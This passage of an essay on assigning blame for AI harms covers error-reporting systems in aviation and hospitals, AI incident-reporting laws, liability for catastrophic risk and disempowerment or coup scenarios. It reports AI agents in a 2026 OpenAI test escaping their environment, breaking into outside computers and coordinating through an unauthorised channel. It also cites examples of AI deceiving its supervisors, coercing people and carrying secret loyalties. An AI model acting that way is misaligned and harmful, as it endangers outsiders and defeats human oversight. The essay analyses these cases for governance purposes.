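Blame also has to reach the people who receive a reviewer's demands. A reviewer can ask for 50 more colleagues, but a manager who loses nothing when the system fails has little reason to pay for them. Htin wants courts to treat an organisation as negligent if it puts a person in charge of an AI system without designing the work around what people can do. He also wants courts to presume that a developer was negligent after an unexplained harm unless it can show that it followed a recognised safety standard. Both rules would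 move some of the loss to those who can prevent it more cheaply. However, a developer could satisfy the second rule with good paperwork unless the standard requires evidence that overseers actually catch errors.

The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to give overseers the necessary competence, training and authority. It does not set a ratio of reviewers to decisions, so an organisation could appoint well-trained people and still give them far too much to check.

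Whoever sets the agents' permissions may be able to solve the problem without hiring anyone. If only 5,000 of the million daily actions could do serious damage, such as deleting records or moving large sums, the company could block those until a person approved them. The 100 reviewers can read 6,000 actions a day, so they would have time to check all 5,000, and penalizing carelessness would then serve a purpose. But a reviewer usually cannot change the permissions, so the executive who can should also be held responsible for not doing so.

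## What blame does to the reporting of errors

An executive who sets an AI agent's permissions needs to know which permissions have already caused trouble, and the people who know are often the ones who caused it. For example, an engineer who notices that an agent has opened files it should not have may be the person who gave it access. If she expects to lose her job over the mistake, she has a good reason to remove the access without telling anyone.

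Punishing mistakes can make a system less safe. Staff who fear punishment report fewer errors, so managers and regulators learn about fewer small failures. A weakness that has caused only near misses can then remain uncorrected until it causes an accident.

Take an air traffic controller who lets two aircraft come too close, without hurting anyone. If she reports it, she suffers a penalty *s*. If she stays silent, there is a chance *q* that somebody finds out, and she then suffers the same penalty plus an extra penalty *c* for hiding it. Leaving conscience aside:

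reporting pays when q × (s + c) ≥ s

Suppose a hidden error has a 10% chance of being discovered, and the penalty for the error is $10,000. To deter someone from hiding it, the additional penalty for hiding it must be at least $90,000. Doubling the penalty for the error doubles that figure to $180,000. If the error itself carries no penalty, any penalty for hiding it is enough.

A harsher sanction can weaken deterrence. In the earlier example, a 20% chance of detection and a $50 million sanction gave an expected loss of $10 million. If doubling the sanction to $100 million scared so many employees out of reporting errors that the chance of detection fell to 8%, the expected loss would drop to $8 million.

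In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit high ground near Washington on its approach, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. In the presentation *Learning from Incidents*, Christensen (2007), an official of the Danish aviation regulator, says the crash led to the first reporting system in the US. In this case the United crew had spoken up, but there was no way to pass the news on to other airlines.

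Aviation needs such reports more than road safety does because air accidents are rare. Marc Baumgartner, president of the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, told FlightGlobal that serious car crashes are common enough for engineers to learn from them without reports. An official at Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, guessed in the same article that more than ten incidents go unreported for each one a controller reports.

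### Hospital units that recorded more errors

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) studied eight units in two teaching hospitals, expecting well-led units to make fewer medication errors. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units every day and collecting confidential reports from staff. Separately, nurses, doctors and pharmacists rated their unit and its nurse manager.

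The recorded rate ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per thousand patient-days and was higher where staff thought better of their manager. Its correlation with ratings of the manager's coaching was 0.74, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly.

Edmondson concluded that staff under good managers reported more mistakes because they were more willing to report them, not because they made more. Her best evidence comes from splitting the errors by how the investigators learned of them. Errors that came to light only because staff volunteered them had a correlation of 0.79 with the manager's coaching. For errors that the charts also revealed, the correlation was 0.31, which could easily be chance. If the well-led units had made so many more mistakes, that second correlation should have been strong too.

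A second researcher, who had not seen the error rates or the survey, observed the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. His ranking largely matched the error rates. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial". Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) quotes another nurse who felt like "a two-year-old who had been bad".

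With only eight units, a correlation has to be above about 0.7 to be statistically significant. The survey question closest to the theory, whether staff hold mistakes against people, had a correlation of only 0.44. Edmondson also accepts that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors they revealed, so she could not show that the open units were safer. But a hospital that rewarded the unit with the fewest recorded errors might well have rewarded the one where staff were most afraid.

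### Denmark's change of law

In 1997, Denmark's freedom of information law forced the aviation regulator to reveal what was in the reports it received. By 1998, according to Christensen, the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level. He attributes the fall to the disclosure and mentions no change in penalties.

Something similar happened in the Netherlands. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines crew at Schiphol had to abandon a take-off in poor visibility because a vehicle was towing a Boeing 747 across the runway. A court later found three controllers partly to blame but did not punish them. The journalist Moxon reports that Eurocontrol linked the prosecution to a 50% fall in incident reports. The trial alone seems to have been enough to discourage reporting. Dekker and Laursen (2007), in *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting*, add that when courts threaten to expose people who have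 reported in confidence, reporting may stop completely.

In 2000 the head of the Danish controllers' association went on national television to explain why his members were not reporting. Parliament changed the law unanimously the next year. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) describes the new rules:

- Pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports must report certain events, and anyone who fails to do so can be fined.
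- Nobody may prosecute or discipline a person on the basis of a report that he or she files within 72 hours.
- The reports are exempt from freedom of information law, and revealing who filed one is an offence.

The immunity does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or drug and alcohol abuse. If a pilot reports a controller's error, the law protects the controller only if she reports it too, so staying silent is risky when someone else saw the error. In terms of the reporting condition, Denmark cut *s* to almost nothing for most errors, kept *c* above zero and raised *q*.

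Controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the change and 980 in the year after, according to GAIN's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by an international network for sharing aviation safety information. The comparison exaggerates the improvement, because the 15 seem to have been only about aircraft that came too close together, while the new rules covered many other events. Reports of aircraft coming too close roughly tripled, from 15 to between 40 and 50. Pilots' reports rose by more than 75%, according to ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper that Denmark presented to the UN's aviation agency.

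These figures cannot show which change mattered most, because Denmark made reporting compulsory, confidential and safe from punishment at the same time, and the air traffic company also briefed its controllers at length. The collapse in reporting after 1997 suggests that confidentiality mattered a good deal.

The reports also prompted the regulator to run a safety campaign in autumn 2002, because many described aircraft straying onto runways. The regulator traced the problem mainly to leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout. Reported cases involving private aircraft rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 by 2006. The fall probably reflects safer runways rather than less reporting by pilots, because reports of all kinds averaged about 3,700 a year over the period, slightly more than in 2002.

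### The American system

In April 1975, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and can suspend them, started a voluntary programme for reporting errors. Within months it arranged for the space agency NASA to run the programme, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). The reports go to NASA, which cannot punish pilots, rather than directly to the FAA.

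A pilot sends NASA an account of what happened, with her name on a separate strip. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it without keeping a copy. It removes anything else that might identify the people involved and passes on urgent warnings. But it forwards reports of accidents and crimes with the names attached.

The stamped strip is useful if the FAA learns of the violation in some other way. It can still rule that the pilot broke the rules, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

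- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that she is not competent to fly.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of the rules in the previous five years.
- She sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when she should have known about it.

The waiver removes the penalty but not the ruling. Because the ruling would disqualify her from another waiver for five years, she still has a reason to be careful.

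### Deciding which errors to forgive

Both systems forgive honest errors but punish worse conduct, an approach that people in aviation call a just culture. The GAIN report rejects a "no-blame" culture because employees would not respect an amnesty that covered sabotage or drunkenness. The psychologist James Reason writes in the report's foreword that organisations that have tried to separate the two kinds of conduct judge only about 10% of the actions behind bad events to be culpable.

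GAIN draws the line for punishment at recklessness. A reckless person knows about a serious risk and takes it without good reason, while a negligent person fails to notice a risk they should have noticed. One argument for sparing the negligent is that the threat of punishment cannot deter someone who is unaware of the danger. But the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, which GAIN quotes, says the threat gives people an extra reason to look for danger.

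The Code seems right about risks that people would notice if they tried harder. In Skitka's experiments, for example, students made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their accuracy. But people who fear punishment also leave some errors unreported. Punishing negligence is therefore easier to justify when inspectors or instruments would catch the error anyway than when only the person who made it knows about it.

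Under Reason's substitution test, blame is probably inappropriate if an equally qualified colleague might have done the same in the circumstances. Awkwardly, the test clears everybody when a whole team has got used to taking the same shortcut. Another of his tests is whether the person knowingly did something that an average operator would recognise as making a critical error more likely, such as working while exhausted after a double shift.

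Protection for people who report errors also depends on who judges their conduct. In Denmark, investigators decide whether a case is serious enough to reveal to managers the identity of the person who reported it. Alaska Airlines left the decision to managers, who could withdraw protection after a "series of errors", defined as more than one. New Zealand's regulator tried to act only on recklessness, but the law also made carelessness an offence. The regulator believed this was why many people in aviation hesitated to report errors.

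People who decide whether to blame someone for an error already know how it turned out. In 1991 Robert Caplan and colleagues asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in a set of cases that had gone wrong, changing only whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. The share of "appropriate" ratings was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent. People who judge a fatal error are likely to see recklessness in conduct they would have forgiven if everyone had survived.

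### Managers and victims

Protecting people who report errors can harm others. If a hospital treats every error as a fault of "the system", it may never examine the decisions behind that system, such as a manager's decision to leave the night shift short of nurses. Victims may also need evidence for a claim, or want someone to answer for what happened. The Danish and American rules avoid part of this problem by excluding accidents from protection. Hospitals cannot avoid it so easily, because many of the errors they most need to hear about have already hurt somebody.

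The usual way to protect error reporting is to keep the safety investigation separate from the court. New Zealand's regulator says information may pass between the two only in special cases, for example if someone caused unnecessary danger. Britain's regulator promises not to prosecute inadvertent breaches that it learns about only through a report, unless they amount to gross negligence. This protects only the report, so a court can still judge the act using radar recordings or other witnesses.

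A safety investigation does not have to shield managers. In July 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people. A controller at the Swiss company Skyguide was handling the traffic alone while his colleague rested. In 2004 a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed the controller. German safety investigators reported the same year that Skyguide's managers had for years tolerated controllers working alone. In a separate trial, a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide staff in 2007, including three managers, who received suspended prison sentences.

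Separating error reporting from punishment makes it harder to hold people accountable, especially when their own statements are the main evidence, as they were against Mark Withnell in the Robodebt case. This is less of a problem in aviation because radar and cockpit recorders provide independent evidence.

### What AI developers must report

AI developers can also record what their agents do, but they own the records. The table compares what California, New York and the EU ask them to report.

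| Rules | What developers must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same four kinds | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice, for companies that sign it | Serious incidents, including deaths, major damage and serious cybersecurity breaches | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

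Both American laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines the four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The risk must be one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage.
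- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

The first three involve harm that has already happened. Aviation reporting systems collect near misses and handle accidents separately, whereas these laws mostly cover accidents. An agent that broke into a stranger's computers without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer would probably not count. A high threshold may be practical, because agents that take millions of actions could produce more minor incidents than any office could read. But Danish officials found the problem airport by looking through many reports of minor incidents.

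The reports can also contain very little information. California asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists the same four items for New York. Neither list includes the cause. In New Zealand, an aircraft owner or organisation that reports a serious incident must also investigate the causes and submit its findings within 90 days.

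California exempts the reports from its public records law. The attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The attorney general also enforces the act, so California has no neutral recipient like NASA. New York has none either, because the office that runs the scheme will enforce parts of the law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The EU's AI Act requires officials to keep such information confidential, but the AI Office also supervises the companies that report to it.

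SB 53 offers nothing like the FAA's waiver either, and it caps its civil penalty at $1 million per violation. If reporting an incident would cost a company $50 million in lawsuits and lost business, and being caught hiding it would add only $1 million, reporting is cheaper only if the chance of discovery is at least 98%. Hiding the incident would be less attractive if discovery also damaged the company's reputation for honesty, as it probably would. Full immunity would be hard to justify, however, because a developer that injures strangers should still compensate them.

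### Protection for employees

Employees can make discovery much more likely, so protecting them is important. SB 53 forbids developers to silence or punish certain employees who report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act, to the attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to investigate. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But these protections apply only to staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

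New York's general whistleblower law protects employees who disclose a substantial danger to public health or safety. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice also promise not to retaliate against staff who tell the AI Office about serious risks.

Unlike the Danish law, which protects people who report their own mistakes, these rules are designed for people who report an employer's wrongdoing. An engineer who admits giving an agent the wrong permissions may be safe from retaliation for speaking, but her employer can still discipline her for the mistake. Developers could fix this themselves by promising not to punish honest errors that staff report promptly. Staff would also judge that promise by how the company treats people, and OpenAI's dismissal of researchers may influence them more than any written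 policy.

Krishnan reports that several senators backed Chris Painter's call for more public reporting of AI incidents. But Denmark's experience in 1997 is a warning against simply publishing every report. Denmark later began publishing an annual analysis without names, which gives others most of the lessons with much less risk to the people who report.

### Blame from the public as evidence

People outside a company can complain without fearing for their jobs, so they may provide information that its staff withhold. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, propose using public blame in this way. The two researchers at the University of Victoria in Canada agree that an AI system cannot be morally responsible and that blaming it can shield the people who built it. But they think the form of the blame can help investigators work out what went wrong. They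 distinguish three kinds:

| Kind of blame | Typical complaint | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | "I don't know how it works" | The system is too opaque |
| Diminished control | "I couldn't change what it decided" | People have lost too much authority to the system |
| Condemnation | "The AI is unethical" | The system has crossed a moral boundary |

Complaints about Robodebt fit this scheme quite well. Many people could not understand how the government had calculated their debts or get anyone to correct them, and both problems were real. But the article is an opinion piece, and Killoran and Park do not test whether the kind of complaint reliably indicates the cause. Someone who says he does not understand a decision may be dealing with an opaque system, a simple bug or a badly written letter.

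Their main example also shows how incomplete complaints can be as a record of errors. In 2023, families of deceased patients sued the American insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that it used an algorithm called nH Predict to deny necessary care. They claimed that the algorithm had a 90% error rate and that UnitedHealth relied on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says human reviewers made the decisions, using the algorithm only as a guide. The alleged error rate is based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. If 10,000 patients were denied care and 100 appealed, 90 successful appeals would be good evidence of a problem, but would not show how many of the other 9,900 denials were wrong.

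## Irreversible harm and actors who no longer need public support

Complaints and incident reports help only while there is still time to act on them. Some harms are so large that no later judgement matters, even if everyone knows who caused them and those responsible sincerely accept the blame. Blame can also fail when the responsible party no longer needs anything from the people blaming it.

### When the judgement comes too late

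Since blame works only through anticipation, the actor must expect that a forum will still exist after the harm. If *f* is the chance that it will, the deterrence condition (leaving out other ways of escape) becomes:

care pays when p × s × f ≥ g

The courts still function after an ordinary accident, so *f* is close to one. If an accident would end organised government, *f* is close to zero, and no sanction is large enough to make up for that. Even a smaller disaster can cause more damage than the company could pay for.

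Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives an example of how this distorts a decision. A developer has $5 billion in assets, and its AI system could cause $200 billion of damage. Three safety programmes would reduce the chance of this damage from 2% to 1%, 0.5% or 0.1%. The table shows the average cost of each choice, in millions of dollars, if the developer must pay for any harm, whether or not it was careless.

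| Safety programme | Price | Chance of disaster | Total cost to the developer | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 4,000 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 400 |

The developer does best with the basic programme, although the comprehensive one is much cheaper for society. Ramakrishnan prefers a negligence rule, under which the developer pays only if it took less than reasonable care, so better safety could save it from bankruptcy. On his figures, if a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer would spend $50 million and owe nothing, which is less than the $60 million it would otherwise pay. But even under this rule it would never buy the comprehensive programme for $200 million, because having no programme costs it only $100 million on average.

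The people who run the company would suffer in a catastrophe too, so they have a reason to be careful even if no court could hold them liable. However, they would keep much of the profit if a gamble succeeded and share the loss with everyone else if it failed. A founder might accept a 1% risk of her own death in return for great wealth. Her risk and reward would be the same if the gamble also put everyone else at a 1% risk of death, but with eight billion people exposed, the expected toll would be 80 million deaths.

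Her fear for herself also stops restraining her if she thinks a rival will cause the catastrophe anyway, since she would give up the profit without saving herself. But holding back often lowers the risk even when a rival goes ahead. Suppose two developers each consider a shortcut that carries a 1% chance of disaster, and the two risks are independent. If both take it, the total risk is about 2%. If only one does, it is 1%. Restraint is pointless only if the same disaster would happen regardless, for example because the danger comes from whichever system is finished first and the rival would be no more careful.

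### Making developers pay for near misses

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, wants courts to collect the penalty while someone can still pay it. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes that they use punitive damages, which are payments on top of compensation. The scheme would work as follows:

1. An AI system causes harm that its developer can afford to pay for.
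2. The way it failed suggests that it could have caused a catastrophe.
3. The jury estimates how likely that catastrophe was when the developer deployed the system, and how bad it would have been.
4. The court adds the average cost of that risk to the ordinary compensation.

In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial and cannot find enough willing participants. It deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from its supervisors. The drug then injures 100 people, each of whom suffers $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation is $10 million. The jury decides that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion:

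0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each participant would therefore receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

That award covers the whole risk only if every such deployment leads to such a lawsuit. If only one in ten did, the award would have to be $20 billion to have the same average effect, because the other nine developers would pay nothing. Few developers could afford that, so the original problem would return.

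American law would have to change first. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are wary of awards that are many times the compensation. In the example, the award is 200 times the compensation. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could make the change.

A harder problem is that nobody can measure a 0.2% chance of something that has never happened. If the jury thought the chance was 0.02%, the award would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil replies that a regulator has to make the same estimate, at least implicitly, and before any system has failed and shown how it fails. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks regulation avoids the problem, but a regulator who only has to decide whether a system is safe enough may not need such an exact figure.

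Developers might also remove the small failures without reducing the large risk. A reader raised this objection to Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and Weil accepted that it was a real danger. He would base the damages largely on how closely the risk of the small harm tracks the risk of the catastrophe, so that developers save most by reducing both. He also concedes in his comments on the proposal that it would work badly if developers expect near misses to be rare. If an AI system behaved well until it could do enormous harm, there would be no earlier case in which a court could award those damages.

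The scheme could also make the reporting problem worse. Ramakrishnan warns that any liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the dangers of their own systems, and society relies on them for most of what it knows about those dangers. Near-miss damages would discourage them further. In the clinical trial, evidence that the system had deceived its supervisors would raise the developer's liability from $10 million to $2.01 billion, giving it a strong reason not to look for that evidence. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to look for harm or to disclose it. He also suggests making directors personally liable after a catastrophe if they had not employed independent investigators, but he doubts that either measure would be enough.

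Some of those who contribute to a catastrophe can't be held liable for it. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it and catch up, and OpenAI hurries to stay ahead and releases something harmful. Meta would have contributed to the disaster, but no court would plausibly hold it liable.

### Approval before harm

A regulator that must approve a system in advance can act before anyone is hurt. Aircraft makers and drug companies already work under such rules. The regulator can block a sale the company wants to make now, so its power does not depend on whether the company could pay for the damage or whether a court would survive to order payment. In Ramakrishnan's example, a regulator could require the comprehensive programme as a condition of release.

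Steven Shavell, who described the judgment-proof problem, compared liability with safety regulation on four points in 1984. Liability works better when companies understand the risks better than a regulator would, and it usually costs less to run because courts act only after harm occurs. Regulation works better when companies could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. There are strong arguments for both in the case of advanced AI, since developers know far more than officials do and could also cause far more harm than they could pay for.

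Weil stresses how little regulators know, and expects them to make some rules too strict and others too lax. He thinks rules spread known safety practices well but do little to make companies look for new ones. He also blames regulation for almost entirely stifling nuclear power in the US, where engineers at least knew how to build a safe plant. Nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so in his view the only rule that could guarantee safety is a ban on models above some level of capability. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, he adds that liability does not require society to agree beforehand on how dangerous AI is.

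These are good reasons to expect a regulator to make mistakes, but they do not make liability effective in the cases where it has no force. If nobody can say what would make a system safe, a regulator can at least refuse permission until somebody can. Ramakrishnan himself seems to have moved in this direction. In September 2024 he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation of AI might be premature, because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 he was calling for independent parties with the legal power to check developers' work before harm occurs.

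Weil's own proposal includes a kind of prior approval. He would make developers buy liability insurance that increases with the dangerous capabilities of their models. A developer that could neither find an insurer nor raise enough capital to cover itself would have to keep the system off the market. He admits this is "a bit of a hybrid". But insurers can go bankrupt too, so an insurer has little more reason than the developer to worry about losses beyond what it could pay.

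A permit to sell an AI system would also come too late to prevent harm during internal testing, such as the Hugging Face break-in, so a useful approval system would have to cover some training and testing as well.

### What people can withhold

Prior approval works because the developer needs the permit. Other forums also get their leverage from being able to withhold something the actor needs.

| Who | What they can withhold from a company | What they can withhold from a government |
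|---|---|---|
| Workers | Labour | Work in offices, schools and hospitals |
| Customers or taxpayers | Custom | Taxes |
| Investors and lenders | Capital | Loans |
| Voters | Nothing directly | Votes |
| Officials, police and soldiers | Permits and public contracts | Obedience |

People rarely have to withhold any of these things, because the possibility that they will is often enough. This seems to have been the case for employers in strong-union areas after OSHA's press releases.

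Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that advanced AI could remove this leverage even if no AI system rebels and no official plans it. They distinguish two ways people keep institutions working in their interest. People do so deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and they also do so without trying, because institutions need them. For example, a government that depends on skilled workers for its taxes has a reason to educate children, even if it does not care about them, and one that depends on its citizens to fight has a reason not to provoke them too much.

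In this argument, AI systems become cheaper and better than people at most work. Companies that keep human workers lose out to those that replace them, and governments that keep human officials and soldiers fall behind rival states. Less of the national income goes to wages, so people have less to spend and pay less tax. Strikes and boycotts then do little damage, and the state can ignore protests that it once had to answer. Elections may continue, but between them politicians have less to lose by ignoring what voters want.

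Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing the profits from AI and sharing out the money would move the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens would live on payments from a government that no longer needed them, so the government would have leverage over them instead of the other way round.

This may underrate the vote. Retired people in many democracies live largely on state pensions, pay less tax than workers and cannot strike, yet politicians are notoriously afraid of them, so votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But these governments still depend on everyone else, and one that cancelled an election would face striking workers and disobedient officials. Nobody has seen how well the vote protects people when almost the whole population is in the pensioners' position.

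Researchers can observe today that institutions depend on people's work and spending. In the US, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and labour's share of national income has stayed near 60% for over a century. The claims that AI will replace most human work and that institutions will then stop serving people are forecasts.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the forecast in *Gradual Disempowerment* leaves out resistance. He says the feedback it describes only makes matters worse, as if people would watch their influence disappear without organising against it. In his view, they would respond to what they expect AI to do, possibly long before it happens, much as depositors who expect a sound bank to fail can make it fail. This might lead to serious social conflict, which could slow or reverse the spread of AI.

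Jedlička is surely right that people will resist, and *Gradual Disempowerment* discusses this rather briefly, though it does argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which would make resistance harder. Jedlička uses his historical examples mainly as illustrations, so they cannot show which side would win. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about where leverage comes from, the timing of the resistance matters a great deal, because a general strike loses its power once the economy no longer needs the strikers.

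### The evidence from oil states

Some governments, which political scientists call rentier states, already have a large income that does not depend on their citizens' work. Most of them live on oil, and an oil state has little financial reason to invest in its people. *The Intelligence Curse* (Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, 2025) bases its argument on a comparison with these states. Drago and Laine fear that companies and governments that live on the output of AI will have no more reason to invest in people than oil states do.

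Researchers dispute whether oil has this effect. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, pointed out that oil-rich countries may differ from others in unmeasured ways. They therefore compared each country with itself over time, using data going back as far as 1800, and found no sign that resource wealth prevented democracy. Of 53 countries that relied heavily on natural resources, they classed only eight as possibly harmed.

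Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and reached a different conclusion. Countries produced almost no oil for much of the period. Mexico became the first to produce at least $100 worth per person in a year in 1918, and only four countries did so in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Foreign companies also kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments seized the industry or forced better terms.

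Andersen and Ross therefore looked for a change around 1980. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of the oil producers. The gap was fivefold when only countries that produced at least $500 worth per person counted as oil producers. The gap also remained in statistical models that allowed for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide trends. Most of the 53 countries had become more democratic, but countries without oil had done so much faster.

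Causation could still run the other way. NYU DRI's *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010) describes research by Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte, who argue that war and bad institutions make a country dependent on resources, presumably because other industries cannot survive there. Andersen and Ross partly avoid this problem by measuring oil production per person, which does not rise when the rest of the economy collapses.

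On balance, the evidence favours Ross's side for the period since about 1980. This supports the idea that a government's source of income affects how much it has to listen to the public. The timing also supports this idea, because oil seems to have made a difference only once governments, rather than foreign companies, received the money.

Research on the resource curse supports *The Intelligence Curse* less than it might seem. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013) concludes that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer, which is different from turning democracies into dictatorships. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and is still one. *Natural Resources* (van der Ploeg, 2011) also names diamond-rich Botswana among the countries that have done well. If AI has the same political effects as oil, the danger is greatest for people who already have no say in how they are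 governed.

The comparison with oil states may also understate the danger, because even the richest of these needs people to run its ministries and staff its army, and an AI-powered state might not. Profits from AI may also go to companies first, as oil profits once did. A government that depended on taxes from three or four AI developers would have to listen to them, and might find it hard to hold them to account.

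Drago and Laine propose preventing AI disasters without concentrating control, spreading powerful AI widely, and making institutions more democratic before people lose their economic importance. Spreading AI widely also gives dangerous tools to more people. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025), Drago discussed this tension between central control for safety and wider access. Licensing involves the same tension, because a strict regime may leave only a few companies able to comply.

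### Coups without soldiers

In August 1991, hardline Soviet officials tried to take power in Moscow. An elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Refusal does not always work. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters, but the government found other commanders who would. Even so, a leader who needs thousands of people to obey has to consider that they might refuse.

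Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in a 2025 report that AI could let a few people seize a country with almost nobody's cooperation. In an interview with Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, Davidson described three routes. Someone might turn a country's existing, largely automated armed forces against its government, a private group might build its own AI-controlled force, or an elected leader might use AI to dismantle the checks on his power. A developer could also train systems to be secretly loyal to one person, and others might not find out until it was too late.

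This argument is more speculative than the evidence on oil. It assumes that AI can replace soldiers and officials, that a small group controls that AI, and that nobody else with comparable systems is willing to stop the group. Several competing developers might check one another, and armies may be slow to hand weapons to machines they cannot inspect. But unlike *Gradual Disempowerment*, the argument does not require AI to replace most workers. Replacing the few thousand people whose refusal could stop a coup might be enough.

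Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI systems, especially military ones, to refuse to help with a coup, and they want independent experts to test these systems for hidden loyalties. An AI system that refused an unlawful order would do what the unit in Moscow did. Developers and governments would have to build in that refusal while soldiers can still refuse, because a leader who already commands an obedient automated army has no reason to allow it.

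## The OpenAI agent incidents of 2026 as a test

In 2026 OpenAI still needed customers, investors, staff and governments, so the people who blamed it could withhold something it needed. That summer, AI agents OpenAI was testing broke into other organisations' computers. Within about four months, a victim went public, outside researchers investigated, senators held a hearing, three dismissed employees accused the company of punishing them for working with outsiders, and California sued. The table lists the main events.

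| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Warnings begin to appear inside OpenAI |
| June | Agents get into an Australian government website |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits that the agents were its own |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some of its training |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research report on the attack |
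| About September | OpenAI tells Australia about the June breach |
| 12 September | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promises outside assessors wide access |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses more work and shelves a new model |
| About 1 October | OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers |
| 16 November | California sues, and OpenAI announces agreements with four assessors |

### Who noticed the failures

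According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI says it realised it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it, days after Hugging Face was attacked.

Yet there had been warnings inside OpenAI since May. California alleges that in the weeks before the attack the company ignored or missed signs that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other people's computers. No court has tested this claim. If it is true, better internal monitoring would not have been enough, because someone also had to act on what it found. People outside the company did not see the warnings, so the company could ignore them without immediate consequences.

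The Australian government took much longer to find out. According to IBTimes UK, agents got into a health statistics website in June, and California alleges that they reached non-public data. OpenAI notified the authorities about three months later. At a hearing in Sydney, the company called its response "not good enough". The public, by contrast, heard about the Hugging Face attack three days after it ended. The obvious difference is that Hugging Face noticed the intruders and told people, while Australia apparently had to rely on OpenAI.

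Outsiders know how large the July attack was because OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, examine its internal records. The researchers reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI deserves some credit for giving them access, since the findings were embarrassing and it could have kept the records private for much longer.

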